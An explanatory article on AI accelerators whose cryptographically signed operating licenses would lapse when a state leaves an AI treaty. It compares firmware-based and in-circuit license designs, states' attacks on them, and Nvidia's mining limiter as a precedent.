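# AI chips whose operating licenses lapse when a state leaves a treaty

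## How a chip can depend on permission, and what leaving a treaty changes

An operating license for an AI chip is a small, cryptographically signed file that lets one chip work for a set time or a set amount of computation. If nobody renews the license before it runs out, the chip stops or slows down. Researchers proposed such licenses mainly to enforce American export controls, but they could in principle also support an AI treaty. If the parties to the treaty jointly controlled the signing, a state that left would get no more renewals for its chips.

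An *authorizer*, which might be a company, a government, a treaty body or several states together, would sign the chips' licenses. At some point after a government announced its withdrawal from the treaty, the authorizer would stop signing new licenses for that country's chips. The chips would keep working at first because their existing licenses would still be valid. When those licenses expired, the data centers that depended on them would stop working or drop to a fraction of their speed, without anyone sending the chips a command or entering the country. No treaty in force works this way. This rough sequence is an inference from designs intended mostly to address smuggling, or treaty compliance in general.

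### The chips, the firmware and the key

The chips are *accelerators*, processors built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models, which is mostly multiplying large tables of numbers. Developers use thousands of them together because one is far too slow. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a leading developer training a model on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 accelerators. A job that keeps 100,000 accelerators busy for three months would take a single accelerator 25,000 years.

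A state that unlocks fifty chips in a laboratory has gained almost nothing, because it needs a method that can cheaply unlock tens of thousands. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) therefore aims to prevent the unauthorized use of 10,000 chips or more, which is easier than protecting every chip. O'Gara and colleagues cite an estimate that high-end data-center AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, so a licensing rule could leave phones, cars and laptops alone.

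Every accelerator runs *firmware*, the low-level software that starts and controls the chip. A manufacturer can change firmware without redesigning the chip, so the proposals that are quickest to implement put the license check there. Others build the check into the circuits of new chips, which takes longer but makes the check harder to bypass.

The main designs check licenses with public-key cryptography. The authorizer holds two mathematically linked keys, one private and one public. It never shares the private key, and uses it to compute a signature, a number that depends on both the key and every character of the license. The chip stores only the public key, which is enough to test whether a signature matches a license. If the owner alters one digit of the license, say to turn one week into nine, the test fails. The public key can't be used to make new signatures, so an owner who takes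 the chip apart and reads every bit in it learns nothing that would help to forge a license. Petrie counts this as a main advantage of the method.

The owner might instead try to replace the public key or skip the test. O'Gara and colleagues would therefore keep the public key in memory that nobody can modify, and Petrie would wire it into the circuit. That leaves only the private key to keep secret, and a thief who copied it could sign unlimited licenses. Petrie would require several independent parties to cooperate before the key works. Treaty members would probably want that arrangement anyway, since few states would let a single rival do the signing.

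*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) includes a sample license. It names one chip, contains a number that prevents reuse, and allows 10<sup>15</sup> clock cycles, the basic ticks of a processor. At 1.7 billion cycles a second, a plausible speed for an accelerator, the license would last just under seven days.

Instead of ticks, a license could count other things, and O'Gara and colleagues list elapsed time, energy, arithmetic operations and data moved to memory. The choice would matter when a state leaves the treaty. A license with a calendar expiry date ends whatever the owner does, but the chip needs a clock that its owner cannot set back. A license that counts operations does not run down while the chip is idle, so a departing government could leave most of its chips idle and save their allowances for the one project it cares about.

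### Why designers prefer a lapse to a command

The obvious alternative, a remote off-switch, works only if its command reaches the chips. A government that expects the command can disconnect the data center from the internet, shield the building against radio signals, or move the chips to a place the sender does not know. Petrie (2025) gives this as the reason for building a dead man's switch, a device that needs regular attention to keep running.

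An owner can't keep a chip running by disconnecting it, since a disconnected chip gets no renewals and its license lapses on schedule. States that stay in the treaty can still keep a data center offline, because licenses are small files that someone can carry in on a storage device.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) also proposes chips that need regular cryptographic signatures to keep working, and likens the idea to the remote deactivation of a lost or stolen iPhone. The comparison is slightly inexact, because remote deactivation is a command that a thief can delay by keeping the phone off any network, while the chip's license would expire without any signal.

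Chips that stop when their licenses lapse can also be stopped by accidents or attacks. Petrie notes that if attackers destroyed every copy of the signing key, the chips would never work again, and that a broken network link would keep new licenses from reaching even law-abiding data centers. Petrie therefore advises keeping several copies of the key in different places and making each license valid for days, long enough to repair a connection. A treaty body would add another risk, which Petrie does not discuss but which follows from the design. If its members could not agree to sign new licenses, the chips of the states that stayed in the treaty would also stop as their licenses expired.

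### What happens when the license runs out

"Switching off" a country's chips can mean three different outcomes. In Petrie's 2024 design, the chip does no computation until it receives a valid license. This rule is the simplest to state and probably the simplest to build, but it would stop every use of the chips, from a hospital's diagnostic software to a weapons laboratory's training run.

O'Gara and colleagues also consider chips that keep running at reduced capacity. The effect depends on what the designer slows down. A uniform slowdown would still leave a large owner with substantial computing power, since 100,000 chips at a tenth of their speed do the work of 10,000. Slowing the links between chips would make it hard to train a large model, because training requires accelerators to exchange results constantly over very fast connections, but owners could still run smaller models on single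 chips.

The remaining possibility is that the chip falls back to limited uses. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) is the main proposal of this kind. It describes a "flexHEG", which combines a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that holds an AI chip to agreed rules. In the treaty version, a chip whose rules had expired could perform only a restricted set of computations. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly suggest that chips could block certain functions, such as training, unless they are explicitly authorized. Such a fallback takes less away from a departing state, and it might be the only version that a cautious government would sign.

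### Open exit and secret cheating

Treaties commonly let members leave after a *notice period*. Under Article X of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, a state may withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject have jeopardized its supreme interests. It must notify the other parties and the United Nations Security Council three months in advance and explain what those events are. The other parties cannot veto the withdrawal.

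Suppose an AI treaty copied that rule, with a 90-day notice period and seven-day licenses. If the authorizer kept renewing licenses until the withdrawal took effect, the last ones would expire about 97 days after the announcement. If it stopped renewing them on the day of the announcement, they would all expire within a week, but the state would still be a member and could fairly complain that the others had punished it for using a right the treaty gave it. The drafters would have to choose between these options and write the choice down. Longer licenses would complicate the choice further, because a one-year license lasts about four times as long as the notice period.

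The departing state's engineers can also use the notice period to work on unlocking the chips. This is where leaving a treaty differs most from cheating on it. A state that secretly breaks a treaty still wants to look like a member, so it has to keep its attempts to unlock chips small and hidden. It could lose its whole advantage if an inspector found a broken seal. O'Gara and colleagues borrow a scale that captures this difference. In a "covertly adversarial" setting, attackers will spend a lot but still want to avoid discovery, while in an "openly adversarial" one they will spend a great deal and do not care who finds out.

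A state that has announced its exit falls under the openly adversarial setting. It can assign a national laboratory to defeat the chips' controls, ruin a few thousand chips while learning how they work, and recruit specialists openly. Tamper evidence, meaning features that show someone has interfered with a device, loses most of its value once nobody will inspect the chips. Only tamper resistance still matters, meaning how hard it is to alter a chip so that it ignores its rules.

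Most of the designs are meant for weaker opponents than a government that owns the data center. Petrie (2025) mainly considers a non-state group running a clandestine project with about $1 billion, and treats a nation-state that openly attacks chips in its own possession as the "ambitious" threat model. Hendrycks and colleagues write that firmware measures are not meant to be perfectly secure, but to reduce the expected number of working smuggled chips. That is a reasonable aim against smugglers, but it gives little assurance against a government with its own data center.

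Open exit favors the remaining states in one way: they know about it from the first day, whereas a state that cheats in secret gets ahead while the others keep complying. The remaining states can impose sanctions, resume their own projects or prepare in other ways while the departing state's engineers work to defeat the lock. A lock that delayed the departing state by a year might therefore be worth having even if it eventually failed.

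### From export control to treaties

The idea took its present form in *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington. Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers wrote it in collaboration with the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. The United States had restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, and the Commerce Department had asked for technical ideas to support the controls. Smugglers were already getting chips through. Aarne, Fist and Withers also worried that ever-wider controls would harm American firms and alienate partner countries.

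They proposed putting a hardened security module on every high-performance data-center AI chip. The module would block the chip unless it had current firmware and, where the rules required one, a current operating license from the manufacturer or a regulator. They estimated that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to make the hardware secure enough. As a next step, they recommended tamper-evident chips, which they thought could suffice wherever occasional physical inspections were possible. A state that leaves a treaty would presumably end such inspections, so this intermediate stage helps with export control but does little about treaty exit.

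The CNAS report already lists enforcing international agreements as a later application. Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at the research organization RAND worked on the same mechanism in 2024 under the name "offline licensing", and Petrie's firmware design of that year builds on both the CNAS report and the RAND work. The *flex HEGs memo* (July 2024) listed compliance with a regulatory licensing scheme among the rules that a chip might enforce on itself, and the three-part report *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) sketched comprehensive international agreements built on such chips. O'Gara and colleagues make the diplomatic case most directly, arguing that each country has more reason to accept the rules if it is confident that the others' chips obey them.

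*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Three include firmware-based offline licensing and four include kill switches, which the survey lists as a separate category; only one includes both. An entry in the survey's table means that a proposal contains at least one measure of that type, but does not show that anyone had worked out what should happen to the chips of a state that leaves.

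### No such chip appears to be on sale

As of early December 2026, no accelerator on the market appears to need periodic license renewal. The evidence is clearest for Nvidia, the leading designer, which stated in December 2025 that its GPUs (the graphics processors it sells as accelerators) have no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or backdoors. This is Nvidia's own claim and does not cover other manufacturers, but nothing in the later news contradicts it.

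Software for tracking chips has arrived since then, though knowing where a chip is does not stop it from running. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would require "neocloud" providers outside the United States (companies that rent out AI computing power) to use its Fleet Intelligence tool, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the tool lets Nvidia verify the identity and location of chips, and that the company has disclosed no specific penalties for customers who fail to comply.

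American law does not require such a lock either. The Chip Security Act concerns the location of exported chips. By December 3, the way was clear for the act to enter the annual defense bill, as The Business Times' *US Congress moves closer to adopting tougher China AI chip curbs* reported, but Congress had not yet passed it. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025) noted that the location-verification bill then before Congress would not mandate kill switches.

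The closest commercial example is probably Intel On Demand, which O'Gara and colleagues describe as a system in which customers buy licenses to unlock certain functions of a chip. It shows that a chip can check a license, but not that the check would survive an attack by a state. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of the field, concludes that such mechanisms are feasible in principle but vary in how mature they are in practice.

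Because no licensed chips exist, any treaty would have to deal with chips made without licensing. Koopmanschap and Barten, using figures from the research group Epoch AI, put the number of frontier AI chips in the world at 20.2 million. If none of them needs renewal, all are *unlicensed stock*, chips that would keep working whatever an authorizer did. A firmware update might convert some into *licensed stock* if their owners installed it. The rest would have to wear out or be controlled in some other way. O'Gara and colleagues warn that the unlicensed stock grows every year that manufacturers ship chips without licensing mechanisms.

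Three questions therefore determine whether lapsing licenses could restrain a state that leaves a treaty. Would the lock hold against a government that attacks it openly and has months or years to do so? If it held, could that government replace the lost computing power from its unlicensed stock, its own factories or a supplier outside the treaty? And would states that foresaw this agree to depend on such chips?

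## Licenses checked by firmware on existing chips

The quickest way to bring accelerators already in data centers under a license is to change their firmware. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes the simplest version of this. Petrie estimates that a demonstration would take three months to build and a more robust version six, and that chip makers could deploy it within a year. These estimates are rough because makers publish little about how their chips work inside. In Petrie's version, a regulator signs the licenses. Under a treaty, the authorizer would sign them, and the chip would behave the same way.

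### From the license file to a halted chip

A signed license contains an allowance of clock cycles, the chip's device ID, and a license ID, which works as a serial number. To let a chip that runs at 1.5 billion cycles a second work for 30 days, the authorizer would set the allowance to 1.5 × 10<sup>9</sup> × 60 × 60 × 24 × 30, or about 3.9 × 10<sup>15</sup> cycles.

Petrie chose clock cycles because they closely track the time a chip is in use and every accelerator can already count them. A chip probably also has several clocks, and comparing their readings could expose tampering. Counting arithmetic operations might reveal more about what the owner was doing, but the design only needs to switch chips on or off.

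The chip then goes through the following steps:

1. At startup, it checks that the manufacturer has signed its firmware. The firmware contains the authorizer's public key, so an owner who swapped in a different key would break the manufacturer's signature.
2. It searches its memory for a usable license. The device ID must match the chip's own, the license ID must be higher than that of any license the chip has used before, the allowance must make sense (a negative number fails), and the authorizer's signature must be valid.
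3. If no license passes, the chip reports that it needs one and does no computation until the owner supplies it.
4. If a license passes, the chip permanently records the license ID, adds the allowance to a meter and starts work.
5. The meter counts down as the chip runs. When it reaches zero, the chip halts and goes back to step 2.

The chip records the license ID before it starts work, so an owner can't cut the power halfway through and load the same license again. As a result, a chip loses whatever remains of its current license each time it powers off. An ordinary data center would only have to request another license, but a state that had left the treaty couldn't get one. If its power failed for a minute two days after its chips had loaded 30-day licenses, every chip would lose the remaining 28 days.

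According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the version RAND described would instead cut a chip to 1% of its performance when its license expired. That might keep some services running, but even a hundred thousand chips slowed this much would be far too weak for a leading training run.

### The hardware that the check needs

The license check is software, but it depends on features that the manufacturer must already have built into the chip. Petrie rates the importance of these features as follows.

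| Hardware feature | Why it matters | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware verification and rollback protection | Without them, an owner could load altered firmware, or go back to an older version that has no license check | High |
| Memory that keeps its contents without power and that an attacker cannot easily change | It holds the chip's ID and the record of used licenses; otherwise one license could run a chip forever, or run thousands of chips | High, unless the chip requests a new license at every startup |
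| Device attestation, a report on the chip's own state that the chip signs with a private key | It shows the authorizer that the chip can no longer run old firmware and that the owner is using licenses instead of saving them | Medium |
| Several meters | Comparing them makes a false count harder to produce | Medium |
| Tamper evidence or tamper-proofing | It lets inspectors see signs of a physical attack, or destroys the chip when someone attempts one | Medium |

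With rollback protection, the chip stores the lowest firmware version it will accept, and that number can only go up. Nvidia mentions both firmware verification and rollback protection in its product description for the H100, and Petrie infers from this that the chip has everything the design strictly needs.

It is less clear whether the H100 has enough spare protected memory. Petrie would record used licenses in eFuses, tiny fuses that a chip can blow but not restore, and guesses that a chip might have only tens or hundreds of spare bits. If each license uses one bit and a chip works for five years, the average license would have to last at least 18 days with 100 spare bits, or about two months with 30. Each restart would use up a license early, so the others would have to last longer.

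Petrie's alternative avoids the permanent record. At every startup, the chip generates a request containing random data (a nonce), and the authorizer signs a reply valid only for that request. But a data center must then reach the authorizer whenever it restarts a chip.

### Saving licenses for the day of exit

A chip can hold several unused licenses at once, which Petrie recommends because the reserve keeps the chip working when a renewal arrives late. A state that planned to leave the treaty could use the same feature to stockpile licenses.

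If a chip holds *k* unused licenses and each allows *L* days of work, the chip can run for at most (*k* + 1) × *L* days after the authorizer stops signing, counting the license already in use. Three unused 30-day licenses per chip would give a state at least 90 days with all its accelerators running. With 100,000 accelerators, that would be about enough for a training run as large as those leading developers carry out today.

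A state that left the treaty could not move licenses from its older chips to its best ones, because each license works on only one chip. But it could run its chips in turns, because Petrie's licenses are measured in cycles and have no expiry date. If it had 100,000 chips and three spare licenses for each, it could run 25,000 chips at a time for a year.

Petrie suggests that the authorizer sign new licenses only after device attestation proves that the chip has used its old ones. Issuing short licenses in small batches would also help. With seven-day licenses and one spare per chip, the formula gives at most 14 days. If the chip had a trustworthy clock, an expiry date would be stricter still, because the state could not spread its allowance over a longer period. Tying each license to a fresh request from the chip would probably prevent stockpiling altogether, as long as the chip kept only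 one request open at a time.

These limits also apply to members that do not intend to leave. O'Gara and colleagues list the size of the allowance as an open question, since smaller allowances mean more frequent renewals. On existing chips, the shortage of eFuses may rule out very short licenses. A data center operator worried about a broken network link would want the same reserve of licenses as a government preparing to withdraw, and the authorizer could not easily tell them apart. Still, no stockpile can exceed what the authorizer has issued, so the treaty could cap it in advance.

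### Why the lock needs inspectors

Stockpiling only delays the lapse. To keep using its chips permanently, a government would have to defeat the license check, and Petrie does not claim that firmware could prevent this. He accepts that the design is open to physical attacks, but hopes that they would need expensive equipment and be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider a much stronger attacker than a smuggler, namely one of the most capable governments, which has the chips and perhaps billions of dollars to spend on getting around the controls. They conclude that firmware licenses on current chips are "very unlikely to be secure against state actors", and they think the H100's rollback protection, on which Petrie's plan relies, is probably not secure enough. *Toward a Global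 Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which proposes that a national regulator or a treaty body issue the licenses, also warns that highly resourced actors might tamper with the firmware versions.

The meter is another weak point. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* compares three ways to measure computation and considers reusing the chip's existing counters the weakest against a hostile owner. Engineers built those counters for debugging, and firmware can access them.

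Scher and Thiergart want verification and enforcement measures to make a violation several orders of magnitude harder, for instance by making a forbidden training run take more than 100 times as long, though they think weaker measures can be useful in combination. License checks would fall short of that standard if a state could unlock one in twenty of its chips. The run would then take roughly 20 times as long, assuming that training time depends only on the number of chips.

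Scher and Thiergart see a use for firmware licenses alongside tamper-evident measures such as security cameras, which require physical access to the data center. They rate the licenses as medium in feasibility and estimate that they would take one to three years to develop. Combining the two makes sense while a state remains in the treaty. The firmware stops ordinary unlicensed use, and the cameras would show technicians removing chips from their racks or working on them, which is how a physical attack would probably have to begin. Other members would then have time to protest or withhold the next licenses.

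The firmware would therefore depend on cameras and inspections that a departing state can end. Scher and Thiergart do not discuss this case because they focus on detecting covert violations and set aside withdrawal conditions and enforcement.

Koopmanschap and Barten's regime has a similar dependence. They say firmware licensing reduces inspectors' work, but their regime begins by giving inspectors ongoing physical access to every chip, and its last resort is to cut power to a whole facility. After an exit, the departing government would control both access to the facility and its power supply.

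Some governments might be able to bypass the license check without attacking the chips. The authorizer signs licenses with one private key, and the manufacturer signs firmware with another. Petrie warns that someone could steal the manufacturer's key and make altered firmware look genuine, or persuade an employee to introduce a backdoor. Petrie does not discuss a simpler option, which is for the government of the manufacturer's home country to order the company to sign firmware without the license check. If the United States left the treaty, for example, it could give Nvidia such an order. Firmware licenses would therefore restrain countries that import chips more than the country whose companies design them, unless the treaty also required other members to approve new firmware.

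### Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining

The one large public test of a deliberate limit on graphics chips was commercial. In early 2021, people who used graphics cards to earn cryptocurrency, known as miners, were competing with video-game players for a short supply. On February 18, Wuebbling (2021), in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine*, announced that Nvidia's new card, the RTX 3060, would go on sale on February 25 with driver software that detected when the card was mining Ethereum, a leading cryptocurrency, and cut its mining speed by around 50%. Nvidia would sell miners a separate line of products.

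The mining limit on the RTX 3060 failed within three weeks, and Nvidia was responsible. On March 16, Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*, reported that a driver Nvidia had released to developers and Windows testers the week before lacked part of the limiting code, so cards running it could mine at full speed in some configurations. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Cops to Uncapping Crypto Performance on RTX 3060* noted that this came after claims that several layers of security would make the limiter unhackable. Nvidia said it had mistakenly included code meant for internal development, and withdrew the driver.

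Withdrawing the driver could not undo its release. The cards accepted it because it carried a genuine Nvidia signature, and Smith pointed out that the driver had no expiry date, so anyone with a copy could keep using it. The damage was only partial, because some of the other checks still worked and the driver was for Windows, while industrial miners preferred Linux.

A firmware license could fail in this way. Petrie warns that a single flawed release could remain usable indefinitely on chips whose owners had not updated past it. While a state is a member, the authorizer can require proof that its chips have updated to a corrected version, after which the ratchet blocks the old one. A state preparing to leave would have good reason to delay these updates, and if any of its chips could still run the flawed version when it left, nobody could make it install the correction.

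Nvidia tried again after the first failure. In May 2021, Wuebbling's *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers* extended the limit to newly made RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards, which would be labeled "Lite Hash Rate" and start shipping late that month. (The hash rate is the speed at which a card mines.) Nvidia did not limit the cards that customers had already bought. A treaty could not make that exception, because a firmware design is meant to reach chips already sold. Petrie would legally require their owners to install the update where possible, or make installation a condition of buying more chips or keeping the warranty.

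Within weeks, some software from outside programmers had weakened the extended limit, restoring cards to between 70% and 80% of their full mining speed, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia's anti-cryptomining GPUs have finally been 100% unlocked*. On May 7, 2022, less than a year after the relabeled cards began to ship, the mining-software company NiceHash announced that it could remove the limit completely on some of them, according to The Block's *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround* (2022).

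On September 15, 2022, Ethereum changed to a system that does not use graphics cards for mining, so the limiter no longer served its purpose. On October 13, TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022) reported that the latest driver, version 522.25, no longer contained the limit, although Nvidia had not mentioned this in the release notes. PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* confirmed the removal on an RTX 3080 Ti, whose speed in mining a related currency rose from 75 million to over 103 million hashes a second.

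The partial failures would matter more under a treaty than they did to Nvidia. A miner whose card runs at 75% of full speed loses a quarter of the income, which may make another card more attractive, but a government that recovered 75% of its computing power would have lost very little by leaving the treaty.

The people who defeated Nvidia's limiter also had far less to gain than a government would. Smith estimated that an unrestricted RTX 3060 could earn around $5 a day. If companies and hobbyists with so little to gain could weaken the limit in weeks and remove it within about a year, it would be hard to trust a firmware lock to stop a national laboratory.

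The comparison is not quite fair to Petrie's design, because Nvidia's limiter had to distinguish Ethereum mining from everything else a customer might do with a graphics card, and a mining program it failed to recognize would run at full speed. A license check does not need to identify the work, since the chip runs nothing without a valid license, so Petrie expects it to be simpler to build. Nvidia was also protecting the supply of a consumer product. For a license check, Petrie recommends testing by auditors and attackers who are independent of the chip makers, and rewards for anyone who finds a flaw and reports it privately.

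The reported failures all came through software, so the episode provides no evidence about how long a chip would withstand physical tampering in a laboratory. It does show that the licensing scheme depends heavily on the company that signs the software. Petrie later described the firmware design as the fastest to deploy, but proposed a "significantly more secure" one that would build thousands of separate license checks into the circuits of each new chip, where a mistaken firmware release could not remove them.

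## Thousands of locks built into each new chip

A firmware lock has a single check, so an attacker who defeats it can use the whole chip. The design Petrie published in September 2025 would instead spread thousands of small circuits, called *security blocks*, across each new accelerator. Each block would check licenses independently and control a simple but essential operation, such as adding numbers or routing data. A block without a valid license would stop performing its operation, and the chip's results would be wrong.

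Computer security usually favors attackers, who need to succeed only once, while defenders have to succeed every time. Petrie argues that his design reverses this, because an attacker would have to get past every block without breaking the chip. The argument is convincing for attacks that work on only one block at a time, but weaker for a flaw that all the blocks share, and a government that has left a treaty would have the time and staff to look for one.

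### A license for one random number

A renewal would work as follows:

1. The block generates a nonce, here a random number 128 bits long. The chip's owner passes it to the authorizer.
2. If the authorizer approves, it signs a license that is valid only for that nonce, and the owner loads the license into the chip.
3. The block checks the signature against a public key built into its wiring.
4. If the signature is valid, the block adds a set amount to its *usage allowance*.
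5. Each operation that the block permits reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the block halts the logic it controls.

The parts of the chip that carry nonces and licenses back and forth need little protection, because an owner who tampers with them can lose a license but cannot forge one.

The allowance starts at zero whenever the chip powers on. Petrie does not explain this rule, but if chips started with even a small allowance, their owner could restart them again and again and never need a license. The rule also means that a smuggler who unplugs a chip to move it ends up with one that does nothing.

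Under this rule, a state that has left the treaty would need to keep its chips powered without interruption. The chips would lose their last allowances if the power failed, and a restarted block would produce a new nonce for which nobody would sign a license. Chips with security blocks also have no reserve of spare licenses to load after a restart, as chips would under Petrie's firmware design, so even a brief power cut would permanently stop every chip it reached.

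Ordinary breakdowns would also reduce the stock. Petrie and Aarne (2025) mention in *Part II* of the flexHEG report that Meta's training run for Llama 3, on 16,000 H100s, was interrupted 466 times in 54 days. If each interruption had forced Meta to restart a different server of eight accelerators, 3,728 chips would have lost their allowances, nearly a quarter of the total. The real share would be lower, since not every interruption requires a restart.

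A departing state could save its allowances by leaving chips idle, as with any license that counts operations, but under this design it would have to keep the chips switched on the whole time. The published design includes no clock that would prevent a state from saving allowances this way.

### The numbers behind the design

The circuit that checks signatures makes up most of a security block. A compact version needs roughly 9,000 logic gates, or about 36,000 transistors at four per gate. The random number generator adds as few as 70 more. Petrie rounds the total up to 40,000. Ten thousand blocks would need 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100.

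*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* considers this budget tight. Experience with smart cards and payment terminals suggests that the blocks would need extra circuitry to hide secrets from anyone measuring their power use, and to detect deliberate disturbances. Petrie's main design does not really need the first kind of circuitry, because a block that only checks signatures has no secret to hide. The detectors would still take up room, but even blocks five times as large would occupy only 2.5% of an H100. Fitting thousands of blocks into the chip's layout may be harder than finding the space. Petrie also accepts that a flawed block could stop a legitimate customer's chip.

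An old license would work again if a block produced the same nonce twice. Petrie puts the chance that a new nonce matches one already licensed at about 10<sup>-25</sup>, assuming 36 × 10<sup>12</sup> earlier licenses. His inputs of 1,000 blocks on each of a million chips, with two licenses a day for five years, give 3.65 × 10<sup>12</sup>, about a tenth of that count. The larger figure would fit 10,000 blocks per chip. The correct count lowers the chance to about 10<sup>-26</sup>, so the error does not affect his conclusion.

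A bigger risk is that an attacker makes the generator less random. Petrie would therefore combine several sources of randomness and give some blocks a permanent counter instead of the generator. Those blocks would never repeat a nonce as long as they could record each license they used.

To renew licenses twice a day for a million chips with 1,000 blocks each, the authorizer would need to issue two billion signatures a day, or about 23,000 a second. Computers can do that, but it would be harder for a treaty body if several governments had to take part in every signature. Longer licenses would reduce the number of signatures needed.

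Petrie estimates that each chip would also have to send out about 10 kilobytes of nonces. He warns that this may worry operators who fear leaks, especially in data centers with no outside connection. Smuggled information, if encrypted, would be hard to tell apart from nonces because both look like random data. A government might well refuse to send such files from a military data center to a foreign authorizer.

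### A block without cryptography

Some governments may know of unpublished weaknesses in signature algorithms, and a large enough quantum computer could forge the signatures in common use today. No update could repair the check, because it is part of the circuit. Petrie would therefore put several kinds of block on each chip, using different algorithms, and ideally include some that use no cryptography.

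A block of this last kind would hold 10,000 secret bits (ones and zeros), and the authorizer would keep a copy. The block's nonce would specify 50 positions in the secret, and a valid license would have to supply the bits at those positions. Each license would reveal up to 50 bits to the chip's owner, so Petrie proposes renewing these blocks' licenses monthly instead of daily. He allows for about 100 licenses over five years, which would reveal at most 5,000 bits, or half the secret.

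After five years, an attacker would know roughly 25 of the 50 bits in the next request and would have to guess the other 25. That leaves 2<sup>25</sup>, or about 34 million, combinations. If the block enforced a one-second delay per guess, trying all of them would take about a year.

This estimate is for a block at its weakest. If a block had revealed only a quarter of its secret, the same search would take around 6,000 years. An attacker could break an old block in less than a year, because the right guess would come, on average, halfway through the search, and some requests would happen to cover more of the revealed bits. Even then, the attacker would gain only one month's license for one block. Every other block of this kind would have its own secret, though a state could work on all of them at once.

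### Saving up allowance before leaving

Each license fits only the block's current nonce, so an owner cannot store licenses for later, as it could under the firmware design. The owner might still accumulate allowance, because a block can presumably issue another nonce once it has accepted a license, and Petrie's rules set no maximum on the total allowance. A member that requested renewals twice as often as it needed them would build up a reserve.

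The simplest remedy is to cap the allowance in each block. If the cap equaled seven days of work at full speed, a departing state with 100,000 chips could run all of them for a week, or 25,000 at a time for four weeks while the others idled with their power on. That is much less than the 90 days that three spare 30-day licenses would give under the firmware design.

The authorizer could also limit how many licenses it signs for a country. But in Petrie's main design a nonce is only a random number that doesn't identify the chip that produced it, so the country could choose which chips to license, perhaps including some it had never declared. Each chip could prove its identity by signing its requests, but it would then need to hold a secret key, which the blocks in Petrie's main design avoid.

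### What a hostile state could attack

In a treaty exit, the relevant opponent is the state in Petrie's "ambitious" case, which openly unlocks its own chips. He notes that such a state may have helped to design or manufacture the chips, and may already have the people and tools for sophisticated physical attacks. Petrie and Aarne add that it might assign thousands of technical experts to unlocking them.

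The main attacks on the blocks differ in what they would cost such a state.

| Attack | What makes it costly | Proposed defense |
|---|---|---|
| Running only work that avoids the blocks | The attacker must find useful paths through the chip that no block controls | Auditors check that several blocks control every path |
| Disturbing the chip, for instance with a laser, so that a check fails | The method is unreliable against one circuit, and there are thousands | Checks at random times; detectors that reset the allowance |
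| Rewiring the blocks | Each chip needs thousands of edits, on features too small for most common tools | Lock and essential logic placed side by side, so that an edit risks ruining both |
| Reading secrets from the chip | The main blocks hold none | In other kinds of block, a separate secret for each |
| Breaking the cryptography | The attacker needs an unpublished weakness or a quantum computer | Several algorithms on each chip |

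The number of blocks matters a great deal when an attacker has to repeat the attack on each one. Suppose a laboratory could disable a block without harming the chip 99.9% of the time. If it had to disable every block, about 37% of chips with 1,000 blocks would survive, compared with about one in 22,000 chips with 10,000 blocks.

The work would also be slow. A laboratory with 1,000 machines would need almost two years to treat 100,000 chips with 10,000 blocks each if every block took a minute, and 114 years if every block took an hour. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* similarly concludes, without giving such figures, that editing or probing thousands of chips one at a time would be economically implausible even for a highly capable state.

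These calculations assume that the attacker has to disable every block. Petrie says so in one place, but elsewhere he says the attacker would have to disable a majority. The difference could be important, because manufacturers routinely sell chips with faulty sections switched off. A state might be content to unlock half of each chip, if the locked half did not spoil the results.

A protective enclosure would add to the cost of each attempt. Petrie and Aarne describe enclosures with sensors that permanently disable the chip when someone breaks in, for example by sending a damaging voltage through it. They report that nobody has publicly broken the devices with the highest American security certification, which IBM and Private Machines sell. They still think nation-states could probably defeat the best current enclosures, though the cost per device is hard to estimate.

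The blocks offer much less protection against a mistake they all share. If every block had the same logical error in its license check, a state that found the error could exploit it on every chip, perhaps without opening one. The manufacturer could not correct the error on chips it had already delivered. The risk of a shared error is another reason Petrie wants several designs on each chip.

### Sabotage before the chips are delivered

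*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* treats a backdoor inserted during design, manufacturing or packaging as the more serious threat from states, because it could affect every chip in a production run. Petrie proposes that auditors examine the final design, then take apart a random sample of finished chips and compare them with that design.

Sampling should work fairly well if only some of the chips lack working locks. If 10,000 of a million chips had been altered, a random sample of 300 would include at least one altered chip about 95% of the time. But the examiners would have to recognize the alteration. Petrie and Aarne point out that states bound by a treaty may take part in designing and making the hardware, and could leave subtle weaknesses that would be very hard to rule out. A state that had planted such a weakness could wait to use it until after leaving the treaty.

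Another government might instead plant a weakness to stop other countries' chips or make them produce errors. Petrie's security goals therefore include preventing anyone from using the blocks to disrupt legitimate work or steal data. A member would want to inspect the design to protect itself as much as the treaty.

Building the lock into the circuit does solve one problem with firmware licenses, which is that the government of the manufacturer's home country could order the company to sign firmware without a license check. The company could not make a similar change to finished chips whose public key is part of the wiring. The government could still order it to make new chips without locks.

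### Stolen keys and lost keys

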